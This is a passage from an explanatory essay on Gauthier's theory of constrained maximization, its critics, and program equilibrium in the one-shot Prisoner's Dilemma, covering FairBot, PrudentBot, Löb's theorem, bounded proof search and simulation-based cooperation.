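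One of Sobel's cases has three players, named Row, Column and Level. Row and Column are constrained maximizers, Level is a straightforward maximizer, and defection is each player's dominant move. Row gets 3 if he and Column cooperate while Level defects, and 2 if all three defect. Row and Column each compare cooperation with universal defection, so they cooperate even though Level defects. If Row became a straightforward maximizer, Column would get only 1 as the last cooperator, against 2 from universal defection. Column would therefore defect too, and Row would drop from 3 to 2, so Row does better to remain a constrained maximizer. Level, however, would get less by cooperating, and the others cooperate whether he does or not, so he does better as a straightforward maximizer even though everyone knows he is one.

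Gauthier had written that cooperative arrangements become ineffective if they fail to exclude straightforward maximizers. Sobel's case is a counterexample. Sobel (1996) later pointed out, in *Must Constrained Maximizers Be Uncharitable?*, that Gauthier's definition does not require constrained maximizers to exclude anybody. The difficulty does not arise with two players, because a cooperator who meets a known defector has nobody else to cooperate with.

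Even with two players, Gauthier has shown only that conditional cooperation is better than defection. Mintoff notes that concluding that one should be a conditional cooperator also requires that no other disposition be better, and Danielson's reciprocal cooperator is an obvious candidate for a better one.

### Players who sometimes misread each other

Gauthier called real people translucent rather than transparent, meaning that others can read their dispositions with better-than-chance accuracy but not with certainty. The payoffs determine how accurate these readings must be for his argument to work.

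Let r be the share of conditional cooperators in a population, and suppose everyone else defects. Let p be the chance that two conditional cooperators recognise each other and cooperate. Let q be the chance that a conditional cooperator mistakes a defector for another conditional cooperator and cooperates. In every other case, both players defect and get P.

A conditional cooperator meets another with probability r, and gains R − P if they recognise each other. He meets a defector with probability 1 − r, and loses P − S if he is fooled. His expected payoff is

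P + rp(R − P) − (1 − r)q(P − S).

A defector gains only when he meets a conditional cooperator and fools him. His expected payoff is

P + rq(T − P).

The cooperator does better when rp(R − P) is greater than rq(T − P) + (1 − r)q(P − S). Divide by rq(R − P), and the condition becomes

p/q > (T − P)/(R − P) + ((1 − r)/r) × (P − S)/(R − P).

The first term on the right reflects what a defector gains by fooling a cooperator. The second reflects what cooperators lose to defectors, and it grows as cooperators become rarer. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the right-hand side is 2 + (1 − r)/r. So cooperation between two cooperators has to be more than 3 times as likely as exploitation by a defector when half the population cooperates conditionally, and more than 11 times as likely when a tenth does. Even if almost everybody is a conditional cooperator, it has to be more than twice as likely.

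Suppose a population is half conditional cooperators and half defectors, with p at 0.9 and q at 0.2. A conditional cooperator averages 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9 against other conditional cooperators and 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 against defectors. He meets each type half the time, so his overall average is 1.35. A defector averages 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4 against conditional cooperators and 1 against other defectors, for an overall average of 1.2. The conditional cooperator does better on average, as the condition predicts, because p/q is 4.5 and must exceed 3.

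If p and q stay the same but only a tenth of the population cooperates conditionally, the cooperator's average falls to 0.91 and the defector's to 1.04. Nine out of ten people the cooperators meet are now defectors, and one in five of those fools them, so they would do better to defect. With this accuracy, conditional cooperation does better than defection only when more than two-sevenths of the population, about 29%, already practises it.

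This is why cooperators have trouble spreading when they are few. Their gains from each other shrink in proportion to their numbers, while their losses to defectors do not. If they make up 1% of the population and p is 0.9, they do better than defectors only if they are fooled by fewer than one defector in a hundred. They do much better if they meet each other more often than they would at random. Suppose cooperators are a tenth of the population but have half their encounters with each other. Their average payoff is again 1.35, while the defectors, who now rarely meet a cooperator, get about 1.02.

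Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, refined this part of Gauthier's argument by allowing for accidental exploitation, in which one conditional cooperator recognises another and cooperates, but the other fails to recognise him and defects. The formulas above leave this out because they treat every failure of recognition between two conditional cooperators as mutual defection.

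With these payoffs, one-sided mistakes in recognition do little harm. Suppose each of two cooperators independently recognises the other 90% of the time. They both cooperate in 81% of encounters, both defect in 1%, and in the remaining 18% one exploits the other by mistake. Each is the victim as often as the exploiter, so their average payoff from these accidents is 1.5, which is more than the 1 they would each get from mutual defection. Their overall average is 1.9, compared with 1.81 if all the accidents ended in mutual defection. The accidents are worse than mutual defection only if exploitation is much worse for the victim. If the victim's payoff, S, were −3, the average payoff from an accident would be zero and the overall average would be 1.63.

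Franssen also discussed limits on p and q, the values that measure translucency. One reason for such limits is that p and q are not independent, since both depend on how well the cooperators read people. In the simplest case, a cooperator is equally likely to classify cooperators and defectors correctly. With accidents included, conditional cooperators then do better than defectors if they are right more than 75% of the time in a population that is half cooperators, or more than about 92% of the time in one that is a tenth cooperators. They can never do better with an accuracy of two-thirds or less. Reading people a little better than chance is therefore not enough for Gauthier's purposes.

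### Deceit and the charge of changing the game

A selfish person would do best to seem trustworthy without being so. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, recalls making this point against Gauthier, who replied that people are too translucent to keep up the pretence. Binmore (2006), in *Why do people cooperate?*, does not believe this. He says game theorists call the idea that humans can reliably signal their strategic dispositions the "Transparent Disposition Fallacy". He attributes the idea to Gauthier and the economist Robert Frank, and says Charles Darwin had already considered and rejected it. His only evidence is the many newspaper accounts of successful deceit.

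That is a weak refutation, because Gauthier's argument can hold even with a fair amount of successful deceit. In the worked example, defectors fool one cooperator in five and still earn less than cooperators. The argument depends on how often deceit succeeds compared with how often cooperators find each other, and newspapers don't report the second figure.

But there is a better reason to talk of a fallacy, and it holds however well people read faces. In the Prisoner's Dilemma neither player's choice affects the other's. If players can fix their rules and display them before they move, they are playing a larger game, in which cooperation can be an equilibrium by ordinary standards. The game of choosing dispositions, with its payoffs of 2 and 1, is not a Prisoner's Dilemma. So Gauthier has shown that it would be rational to commit oneself to cooperating if one had the chance and everybody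 could see the commitment, but not that cooperation is rational in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Gauthier could accept most of this and reply that people actually play the larger game, since Rose's character existed before she met Bill and he can see something of it. The dispute would then be about facts. But her character works as a commitment only if she is also unable or unwilling to do what the Foole would do, which is to set it aside once Bill has seen it.

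### When the other player is choosing too

Gauthier has Rose choose a disposition as though everybody else's were already fixed. This is odd, because he insists that when she chooses a move, she must treat the others as also choosing, based on what they expect her to do. Mintoff calls the combination inconsistent. Sobel asked what happens if an agent believes that some other people's dispositions are not independent of her own. Franssen drew the most damaging conclusion, that the argument applies only to a single chooser who enters a population of simple rule-followers. He argued that two rational players facing each other will both choose constrained maximization only under very demanding assumptions.

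With perfect transparency and only two dispositions on offer, the objection does little harm. Conditional cooperation is weakly dominant, so Rose can choose it without knowing what Bill will choose. With translucent players she has to know. Suppose again that p is 0.9 and q is 0.2, and let both of them choose:

| | Bill becomes a conditional cooperator | Bill becomes a defector |
|---|---|---|
| **Rose becomes a conditional cooperator** | 1.9, 1.9 | 0.8, 1.4 |
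| **Rose becomes a defector** | 1.4, 0.8 | 1, 1 |

Rose should be a conditional cooperator if Bill is going to be one, and a defector if he is going to be a defector. Game theorists call this kind of game a stag hunt, after Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts. It has one equilibrium in which both players become conditional cooperators and another in which both become defectors.

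Rose should choose conditional cooperation if she thinks the chance that Bill will choose it is more than two-sevenths, the same figure as the share of cooperators needed in the population. If p were 0.7 and q 0.3, she would have to think the chance was more than 75%. In either case she needs a basis for her estimate. In a population of rule-followers she could count the cooperators, but knowing that Bill is rational doesn't tell her what he will choose, because his rational choice depends on what he expects her to do.

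Gauthier addressed this problem by describing the choice between dispositions as a "heuristic device" for expressing the requirement that a rational disposition should maximise utility, so nobody need ever have made such a choice. Mintoff replies that the problem returns in another form, because Gauthier still works out whether a disposition maximises utility by holding other people's dispositions fixed. Mintoff nevertheless thinks the underlying idea is sound, and rebuilds the argument with players who treat every choice as strategic and predict each other by assuming that the other is rational too.

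### Two cooperators waiting for each other

If Rose and Bill have both become constrained maximizers, and each can see this perfectly, Gauthier says they may expect each other to cooperate, and his whole calculation depends on it.

It does not follow from Gauthier's definition that two of his players will cooperate with each other. Rose cooperates if she thinks Bill is more than 50% likely to, and Bill does the same. If both start out 70% confident that the other will cooperate, they cooperate, and if both start out 30% confident, they defect. Their expectations turn out to be right in both cases. They also know everything about each other's dispositions in both cases, so that knowledge doesn't determine whether they cooperate. Mintoff, who credits the point to several earlier critics including Sobel and Danielson, compares them to two people who each wait for the other to make the first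 move. Philipps thought that two of Gauthier's players could avoid this problem because either could safely move first, but neither player moves first in a simultaneous game.

Once both players have adopted Gauthier's rule, they still face a coordination problem, though it looks easy because both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Gauthier had written about such problems in an earlier paper, *Coordination*, where he defended the conventional conception of rationality that he later rejected for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two constrained maximizers therefore need his revised theory to be willing to cooperate, and some further reason to expect each other to do so.

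One repair is to define a constrained maximizer as somebody who cooperates with all and only those she believes to be constrained maximizers. Then two of them who recognise each other do cooperate. But the definition is circular. To find out whether Bill is a constrained maximizer, Rose has to find out whether he cooperates with constrained maximizers, and she was trying to find out what those are. (J. V. Howard's programs avoided this by comparing texts, but people don't carry a text.)

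The philosopher Richmond Campbell suggested that players could escape the circle by looking for some other property that cooperators have and defectors lack, such as readiness to reciprocate when moving second. Ben would have this property if he were the kind of farmer who repays a day's help with a day's help. Mintoff tightens this to the property that a person would in fact reciprocate, and then gives the counterexample of a man who is trustworthy but not trusting. This man has the property, because he would never exploit anyone who had already helped him. In a simultaneous game, though, he defects because he fears that the other player will exploit him. A player who followed Campbell's rule would cooperate with him even while knowing that he was about to defect, which Gauthier's constrained maximizer is not supposed to do.

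The example is convincing, but it seems to show only that the argument needs a further requirement. A suitable partner has to be trustworthy and also has to trust people who are. Transparent players could check for both. But trust here means expecting the other player to cooperate, so they would have to read each other's expectations as well as their dispositions, which Gauthier's argument as he stated it doesn't provide for.

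### Why not defect when the moment comes?

Suppose Rose has become a conditional cooperator, Bill has seen this, and he is about to hand over his cap. She gets 2 if she hands over hers and 3 if she keeps it. Gauthier says it is rational for her to hand it over, because doing so follows from a disposition that it was rational to adopt.

Gregory Kavka, a philosopher who worked on nuclear deterrence, objected that it can be rational to dispose oneself to act irrationally. In an example he took from the economist Thomas Schelling, a small country may deter a much larger neighbour by disposing itself to resist an invasion, even though resisting would be irrational if the invasion came. David Lewis also judged the disposition separately from the act, so that one may be rational when the other is not.

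Gauthier replied to his critics that calling an act irrational means that one should not perform it, so it makes no sense to recommend a policy and condemn the acts it requires. But that was exactly their view, that one should adopt the policy but not perform the acts. Gauthier also doubted that a rational person could form an intention that she believed it would be irrational to carry out. Mintoff answers that she could, if she exposed herself to influences that made her less rational. He adds that if she couldn't, the same difficulty would stop a straightforward maximizer from becoming a constrained one.

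Gauthier's most appealing reply was that a fully rational person assesses her life in large segments and judges each act by the policy it belongs to. Kavka agreed that this may be partly right, since following plans saves time and makes it easier to work with other people. But a sensible person also reconsiders a plan when the stakes are high and she learns that it can no longer achieve its purpose. For example, if a country threatens nuclear retaliation to prevent an attack and is attacked anyway, retaliating can't prevent that attack.

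Parfit pressed the same point by asking when a disposition has to be useful. In his example, two people are on a desert island, and each can tell how the other is disposed to act. One has a bomb and tries to enslave the other by threatening to set it off. The second reasonably makes himself someone who ignores threats, since nobody gains by threatening such a person. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first threatens to blow them both up unless the second gives him a coconut.

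Gauthier at first held that it is rational to act on any disposition that one acquired in the reasonable belief that it would make one's life go better. He once accepted that this makes it rational to refuse the coconut and die. He later added that one must still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition was a benefit. Parfit then imagined that the disposition had saved the man's life some time ago, and that rescuers had just landed on the beach. Acquiring it was still a benefit on balance, but it would be absurd to die for a coconut because of that. Parfit argued that, to avoid this result, Gauthier should require a disposition to be in one's interests at the time one acts on it.

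This version handles the coconut case, but it no longer shows that keeping promises is always rational. Being trustworthy helps a person while she is negotiating an agreement. She still has a reason to be trustworthy when the time comes to keep it if she is then negotiating another. But if she is not negotiating another and can break her promise secretly and quickly, she would be better off losing the disposition for just long enough to do so.

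Hume's farmers illustrate the difficulty, because once Ann has helped with Ben's corn, Ben would do best to stop being an imitator before his turn to help her. In a simultaneous game between transparent players, by contrast, if Ben changed his mind before the moves, Ann would see it and change hers. The revised version would therefore support cooperation in that game, as long as the players could read each other until the moment they moved. It doesn't support keeping a promise after the other side has performed, which was the Foole's case.

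Parfit also thought the revised version false, because it makes mad behaviour rational. In his example, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber, who watches him take it, sees that threats are now useless. Taking the drug was rational. While the drug lasts, the man burns his own manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. The robber is already convinced, so the fire does no good. Yet the man is acting on a disposition that it is in his interests to have at that moment, so on Gauthier's view burning the manuscripts is rational.

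Gauthier originally started from the standard theory of rationality, that an act is rational if it is expected to be best for the agent. He argued that this theory implies people should believe his own theory instead, because believing it is better for them. Parfit reports Shelly Kagan's objection that this is no reason to think Gauthier's theory true. The two theories are incompatible, so if the standard theory is true, Gauthier's is false, and if the standard theory is false, it doesn't matter what it implies people should believe.

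These objections seem decisive against the claim that an act is rational merely because it comes from a useful disposition, but they don't affect the earlier steps of the argument. Parfit stressed that, under the standard theory too, people should acquire the dispositions that will be best for them. He and Gauthier would therefore advise Rose to become the same sort of person. They disagree only about whether she acts rationally when she then hands over her cap.

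Few philosophers have followed Gauthier. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes attempts to answer the Foole by revising the theory of rational choice as the least influential of the three kinds. Twenty-five years later, Gauthier himself stopped describing rational agents as constrained maximizers. He proposed instead that, provided others do the same, they aim directly at a fair outcome that nobody could improve on without making somebody else worse off. This gives Rose a reason to hand over her cap even when Bill's is already on its way to her, but the Foole would not count it as a reason because he wants to know what he would gain.

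### Choosing an agent to build

Someone who designs an agent to play for him can ignore much of this dispute. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* criticises Gauthier for never specifying how a person would come to constrain her future choices, but a designer can write the rule himself. He also does not have to decide whether the agent acts rationally when it gives up a point to a partner who is certain to cooperate. In the half-and-half population of the worked example, a conditional cooperator brings him 1.35 per encounter after these sacrifices and a defector brings 1.2, so Parfit and Gauthier would both tell him to build the conditional cooperator.

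The designer does have to make sure that the agent keeps its rule. If it can reconsider after the other player has read it, and it cares only about its score, it will reason as Ben did overnight. Other players who understand this will treat it as a defector from the start. The simplest protection is to submit a program that cannot change after the other player reads it and before it moves. A designer who wants a more flexible agent has to give it some reason or habit that survives reconsideration, and so faces Rose's problem.

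The designer can address the waiting problem too. Two agents that each cooperate only if they expect cooperation need a starting expectation, which the designer can set high enough for them to cooperate. He also has to decide whether the agent should exploit unconditional cooperators, as Danielson recommended.

The designer cannot decide alone what other designers will build. If they are all choosing at the same time, they face the same stag hunt as Rose and Bill. If nearly all existing agents are defectors, a conditional cooperator with p at 0.9 and q at 0.2 will lose points however faithfully it follows its rule. For the first designer to build one, almost never mistaking a defector for a cooperator matters more than recognising every possible partner. When conditional cooperators make up one in a hundred agents, one that recognises only half its fellow cooperators but never mistakes a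 defector for one does slightly better than a defector, while one that recognises 90% of them but mistakes a fifth of defectors for cooperators averages about 0.81.

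## Single-play cooperation between programs that read each other

Rose and Bill could leave the exchange of caps to two programs. Each writes one and submits it, and neither can change it afterwards. Each program then receives the other's text and outputs a move. Game theorists call this a program game. The designer no longer has to worry that the agents will reconsider or that they cannot read each other's rules in full.

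A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither Rose nor Bill would gain by replacing only her or his own. This is an ordinary Nash equilibrium in which the players choose programs instead of moves, so it needs no new theory of rational choice. Rose may submit a program that hands over her cap even when Bill's is certain to arrive. The Foole has nothing to object to, because she made her only choice when she submitted the program, and she made it for her own benefit. (A program that never finished running would leave the game without an outcome, so theorists either exclude such programs or count them as defecting.)

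Mutual defection is still an equilibrium. If Bill's program defects no matter what it reads, Rose can't get his cap whatever she writes, so she does best to submit a program that defects too. But program games also have equilibria in which both players cooperate.

### Cooperating with exact copies

The oldest cooperative program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, each gets 2. If Rose submits anything else, Bill's program defects and she gets at most 1. Bill is in the same position, so two copies of this program are an equilibrium.

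One such program cooperates only with programs identical to itself. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls it CliqueBot, because it cooperates only within a clique of identical programs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) traces the idea to a 1984 paper by the economist Preston McAfee. J. V. Howard published his version in 1988, and Ariel Rubinstein presented it again in 1998. Moshe Tennenholtz, who named program equilibrium, used the same program in 2004.

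The reasoning behind CliqueBot resembles an older argument for cooperating in single play. Anatol Rapoport argued in the 1960s that two rational players in the same position will reason alike, so each can expect the other to make the same choice, and both should cooperate. Douglas Hofstadter later called this superrationality. Decision theorists disagree about it because Rose's choice does not cause Bill's, however alike they are. A program game avoids this dispute because Bill's program reads Rose's program and defects if Rose changes hers.

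Tennenholtz also worked out which payoffs the players can get in a program equilibrium. According to his folk theorem, as stated in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024), a pair of payoffs is possible in equilibrium if and only if the players can produce it by choosing their moves independently, possibly at random, and each gets at least his minimax payoff. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the other player can hold him to. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is 1, since a player who defects always gets at least that much.

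Tennenholtz's theorem allows very unequal outcomes. Suppose Rose and Bill submit the same program, which compares the two players' texts and defects if they differ. If the texts match, it always cooperates when playing for Bill but only 60% of the time when playing for Rose. Rose then averages 2.4 and Bill 1.2. Bill has no reason to submit a different program, because Rose's would then defect and he would get at most 1. Rose's rate of cooperation could fall to 50% before Bill would do equally well by defecting. Unlike the folk theorems for repeated games, the theorem does not require the players to care about later rounds.

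Its weakness is that both players must write the same text. J. V. Howard had noticed that a few extra spaces would make otherwise identical programs defect against each other. Oesterheld gave another example in an interview with Filan (2026) in *49*, an episode of the podcast AXRP. One programmer writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect", and another writes "if they are different, defect, otherwise cooperate". The rules are equivalent, but the programs defect against each other because their texts differ. If half of a large population used each wording, everybody would average 1.5 instead of 2. A programmer can add a list of other acceptable texts, but she has to think of them in advance and make sure that each would cooperate in return.

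Looser comparisons are easy to fool. In an early tournament for programs that could read each other, many entries searched their opponent's text for particular words. As Oesterheld recalled to Filan, the winning program contained such words and defected anyway. Gauthier thought people were too translucent to pass as cooperators in this way. To do better, a program has to determine what its opponent will do, however the opponent is written.

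### Cooperating on proof

If two programs each run the other to find out what it will do, they enter the endless loop that J. V. Howard described.

Barasz and colleagues instead studied FairBot, a program that searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise. The proofs start from Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers. These axioms are enough to reason about programs because logicians can code any text as a number, which turns a claim about a program's output into a claim about numbers.

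As long as the axioms prove only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will too. It defects against a program that always defects and cooperates with one that always cooperates. FairBot is therefore a program version of Gauthier's conditional cooperator.

FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself. Vladimir Slepnev first proved this in an unpublished draft, using a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. The outcome is harder to see here because proving that the copy cooperates seems to require first proving that the copy finds a proof that the original cooperates, and so on without end. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent, as they did for two constrained maximizers waiting for each other.

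Löb's theorem applies to any statement P. If the axioms prove "if P is provable, then P is true", they also prove P.

This sounds too good to be true, since one would expect "if P is provable, then P is true" to hold for every P. It does hold for every P if the axioms are sound, but the axioms usually can't prove it. Take the false statement 0 = 1. To prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" is to prove that no proof of 0 = 1 exists, which means that the axioms are consistent. Kurt Gödel showed that consistent axioms of this kind cannot prove their own consistency. So Löb's theorem is useful only for special statements, and FairBot's cooperation with its copy is one of them:

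1. Let P be "FairBot cooperates with its copy". If P is provable, FairBot's search finds the proof, and FairBot cooperates. So if P is provable, P is true.
2. Step 1 relies only on FairBot's code, so the axioms can prove it.
3. By Löb's theorem, the axioms can therefore prove P.
4. Each FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.

The two programs don't have to be identical. Suppose Rose and Bill write their FairBots differently. Let A be "Rose's program cooperates with Bill's" and B be "Bill's program cooperates with Rose's". If A is provable, Bill's program cooperates, so B is true. Likewise, if B is provable, A is true. So if "A and B" is provable, both A and B are true, and therefore, by Löb's theorem, "A and B" is provable. The argument works even if Rose and Bill use different programming languages. It can also work if their programs search for proofs from different axioms, provided the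 two sets have enough in common.

The proof of Löb's theorem replaces the endless regress of programs reasoning about programs with one sentence that refers to itself. Logicians can construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". Suppose that L is provable. The axioms then prove "if L is provable, then P". They also prove that L is provable, because checking a proof is a routine calculation. From these two results they prove P. So if L is provable, P is provable too, and the axioms prove this implication as well. By the theorem's assumption, they also prove that if P is provable, P is true. Together these give "if L is provable, then P", which is equivalent to L. The axioms therefore prove L, so L is provable, and P follows.

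The same reasoning can also produce defection. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, describe a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Two such programs defect against each other, even though each looks more generous than FairBot. The proof is Slepnev's argument with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped throughout. The outcome depends on which self-fulfilling statement the programs try to prove, so a designer who wants to solve the waiting problem should have her program look for proof of cooperation.

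### PrudentBot and Danielson's rule

FairBot cooperates with programs that would have cooperated anyway, so it gives up the extra point it could gain by defecting against them. Danielson thought Gauthier's players gave up the same point unnecessarily. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to gain that point. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

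PrudentBot earns the same payoffs as Danielson's reciprocal cooperator but follows a slightly different rule. Danielson's player checks what its partner would do if the player defected, while PrudentBot checks how its partner treats a third party. Danielson's player would therefore cooperate with a program that cooperated with DefectBot but imitated everybody else, whereas PrudentBot would defect against it.

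The test against a third party is hard to avoid. Barasz and colleagues proved that a program of this kind must cooperate with an unconditional cooperator if it provably cooperates with FairBot and considers only how its opponent plays against it. Both opponents provably cooperate with the program, so it cannot tell them apart. Philipps had made the same point about his first-level rules.

Two PrudentBots avoid the stalemate that Philipps expected between reciprocal cooperators, but only because PrudentBot tests whether its opponent defects against DefectBot using an extra axiom, which states that Peano arithmetic is consistent. A PrudentBot defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Proving that this search fails requires the extra axiom, since the search fails only if Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic cannot prove by itself. With the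 axiom, each PrudentBot can prove that the other passes the test. Each must also prove that the other cooperates with it, as FairBot does, and Löb's theorem guarantees that proof as before.

Barasz and colleagues defend exploiting unconditional cooperators by giving the example of a man with a cold who is deciding whether to go out. The virus could mutate and make him much sicker, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, he is in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a virus that always cooperates, and nobody thinks he should cooperate in return by going out and infecting his friends. The example shows that we needn't care about some unconditional cooperators, but it doesn't answer Gauthier's objection, which was about people.

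Cooperating with an unconditional cooperator can also be in a player's selfish interest, as Oesterheld explained to Filan. Suppose Bill tosses a coin to choose between two programs. The first always cooperates, and the second cooperates only with programs that would cooperate with the first. If Rose's program exploits the first, it gets 3 from that program and at most 1 from the second, an average of at most 2. If it cooperates with the first, it gets 2 from that program and can get 3 by exploiting the second, an average of 2.5. Bill can protect the second program by adding a third that checks how Rose's program treats the second, and so on.

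No program is best against every opponent, because for any program someone can write an opponent that defects against that program and cooperates with all others. Barasz and colleagues proved a similar result for the family of programs that includes FairBot and PrudentBot. If two programs in the family ever behave differently towards a member of it, another member cooperates with one of them and defects against the other. These results are close to Philipps's suspicion that somebody can always answer a rule with a rule one level up, but they don't show that such opponents are likely. One such opponent, TrollBot, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, and there seems to be little reason to submit it except to make trouble.

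### Proofs of limited length

Nobody could run FairBot as described. No general procedure can decide whether a statement is provable, so an unlimited search for a proof might never end. Critch and colleagues therefore limit proofs to k characters. Their version of FairBot is DUPOC, for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". It checks every string of up to k characters in alphabetical order, and defects if none of them is a proof that its opponent cooperates. Their version of the program that cooperates by default is CUPOD, for "Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection".

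The limit on proof length can change the outcome. With a limit of 10 characters, CUPOD cooperates with DefectBot and gets 0, because 10 characters are too few to prove that DefectBot defects. With a limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, it finds the proof and defects. No opponent can exploit DUPOC at any limit, since it cooperates only when it has found a proof that its opponent cooperates. A version of Löb's theorem still holds for proofs of limited length, so two DUPOCs cooperate if their limits are high enough, even if the limits differ.

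No computer could finish such a search in practice, because the number of strings grows exponentially with their length. Real verification software searches for proofs more efficiently, and Critch and colleagues expect their results to hold for it too.

They left open what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved that DUPOC defects and gets 3 while CUPOD cooperates and gets 0, whatever the common limit. Swapping the labels "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program's code into the other's. Because the axioms treat the two labels alike, the swap also turns any proof about the programs into an equally long proof of the swapped statement. The two programs must therefore make opposite moves. If DUPOC cooperated, CUPOD would defect and exploit it, which is impossible, so DUPOC must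 defect and CUPOD must cooperate.

CUPOD, which never exploits its opponent, does badly against both DUPOC and copies of itself. Duclaux and colleagues checked the result in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof. AI agents wrote most of the code, which is about 159,000 lines long.

Limiting the length of proofs also creates a new difficulty, because when a search up to length k fails, the proof that it failed may be longer than k. Duclaux and colleagues illustrate this with a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent is CUPOD. It always cooperates with DUPOC, because DUPOC isn't CUPOD and no proof can show otherwise. But DUPOC can't prove that the other program will cooperate without proving that the other program's search will fail, and nobody knows whether that proof is short enough. If it is, both programs cooperate; otherwise, DUPOC defects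 while the other program cooperates. PrudentBot is harder than FairBot to build with limited proofs, because its test against DefectBot also requires proofs that searches fail.

Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations of eight programs, including DUPOC and CUPOD, in which programs spread if they earned more than average. The payoffs were 3, 2, 0 and −1. When they assumed that the doubtful proofs were too long to find, every population with a random starting mix ended in full cooperation. When they assumed that the proofs were short enough to find, 95.9% did. Mutual defection was still an equilibrium, but the populations rarely or never ended there. Every fully cooperative equilibrium required each player to submit DUPOC at least one time in nine.

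### Copying a simulation

Programs can run each other without looping forever if the loop has an exit. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, added one with the ε-grounded program, which cooperates outright with a small probability, ε. Otherwise it runs the other program, with its own text as input, and copies the result.

Suppose two such programs meet and ε is 0.1. Rose's program will probably run Bill's, which will probably run Rose's again, and so on. At each stage, the program has a 10% chance of cooperating without running anything. Sooner or later one does so, and each program in the chain copies the cooperation of the one it ran. So the two programs always cooperate, after an average of (1 − ε)/ε simulations, or 9 in this case.

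Now suppose that Bill submits this program and Rose submits one that always defects. Bill's program cooperates with probability ε and otherwise copies her defection, so Rose expects

εT + (1 − ε)P = P + ε(T − P).

She would get R by cooperating, so defection does not pay if R ≥ P + ε(T − P), which means

ε ≤ (R − P) / (T − P).

With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, ε can be at most 1/2. Subtracting each side from 1 gives

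1 − ε ≥ (T − R) / (T − P),

which is the condition that the chance of another round, w, had to meet in the repeated game. So 1 − ε plays the part of w. When ε is 0.1, a cooperator expects 2 points and a defector 1.2, a tenth of their totals in the repeated game when w was 0.9.

Rose could also submit a program that defects only some of the time. If it cooperates with probability x, Bill's program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)x, and Rose's expected payoff is 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)x. This rises with x whenever ε is below 1/2, so partial defection also earns her less than full cooperation.

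With other payoffs, a program can gain by defecting occasionally. With Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and ε at 0.4, a program that defects one time in ten averages 3.014, slightly more than the 3 it would get by always cooperating. To prevent this, 1 − ε must also be at least (T − R) / (R − S), which is 2/3 with his payoffs. The same extra condition applies to w for Tit for Tat, to which Oesterheld had compared his program.

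The ε-grounded program is also a conditional cooperator and shares Tit for Tat's limitations. It cooperates with unconditional cooperators, and it gets only 1 − ε from a program that always defects, because it sometimes cooperates without first simulating the other program. A smaller ε reduces this loss but makes the chain of simulations longer. When ε is 0.01, the chain averages 99 simulations, nearly all of them repetitive. Oesterheld suggested to Filan that a clever compiler could recognise the pattern and skip to the end.

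### Simulating both players together

An ε-grounded program sees only one move by its opponent, so it cannot use strategies that depend on a longer history. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, study a device that shows both agents a whole history before they move. The agents are themselves rational players and care only about what happens in reality.

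A single simulation would not help the agents cooperate. Suppose the device simulates the two agents playing the Prisoner's Dilemma and shows the result to the real agents. Agents who have watched a simulation know that they are real and that nobody will see their moves in time to respond. They therefore defect whatever the simulation showed, so cooperating in it achieves nothing.

Kovarik and colleagues therefore let the simulated agents use the device too. Each time an agent uses it, it runs a simulation only with probability p, so the chain of simulations eventually ends. The agents in the deepest simulation move first, without seeing any other moves. The agents one level up see those moves and then make their own, and so on up to the real agents, who see every simulated move. No agent can tell whether it is real or in a simulation observed by the agents above.

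Suppose everyone has cooperated so far, and both agents would respond to any defection by defecting at every later level. An agent considering defection is real with probability 1 − p, in which case defecting gains it 1 point. With probability p it is in a simulation, and the real agents will learn of the defection and defect themselves, so it loses 1 point. Defecting therefore has no expected gain if p is at least 1/2, the same threshold as for w.

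Any pair of strategies has exactly the same expected payoffs in the single-play game as in a repeated game with a chance p of another round, once the repeated game's total is divided by the expected number of rounds. This is because the average weight of each round in a player's payoff equals the probability that the corresponding level of the simulation is the real one.

The folk theorem for repeated games therefore also applies to joint simulation if p is high enough. It allows some unfair outcomes. For instance, one agent could insist on exploiting the other whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten. But Kovarik and colleagues expect players to use the device only by agreement, and presumably neither player would agree to an arrangement that left that player worse off than playing without it.

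Cooper and colleagues showed that programs can do much the same without a device if they share a sequence of random numbers, which lets them agree on how deep the simulations go. Without shared randomness, programs that rely on simulation cannot reach every outcome that Tennenholtz's theorem allows, and the difficulties are greater with three or more players.

### Which programs cooperate with each other

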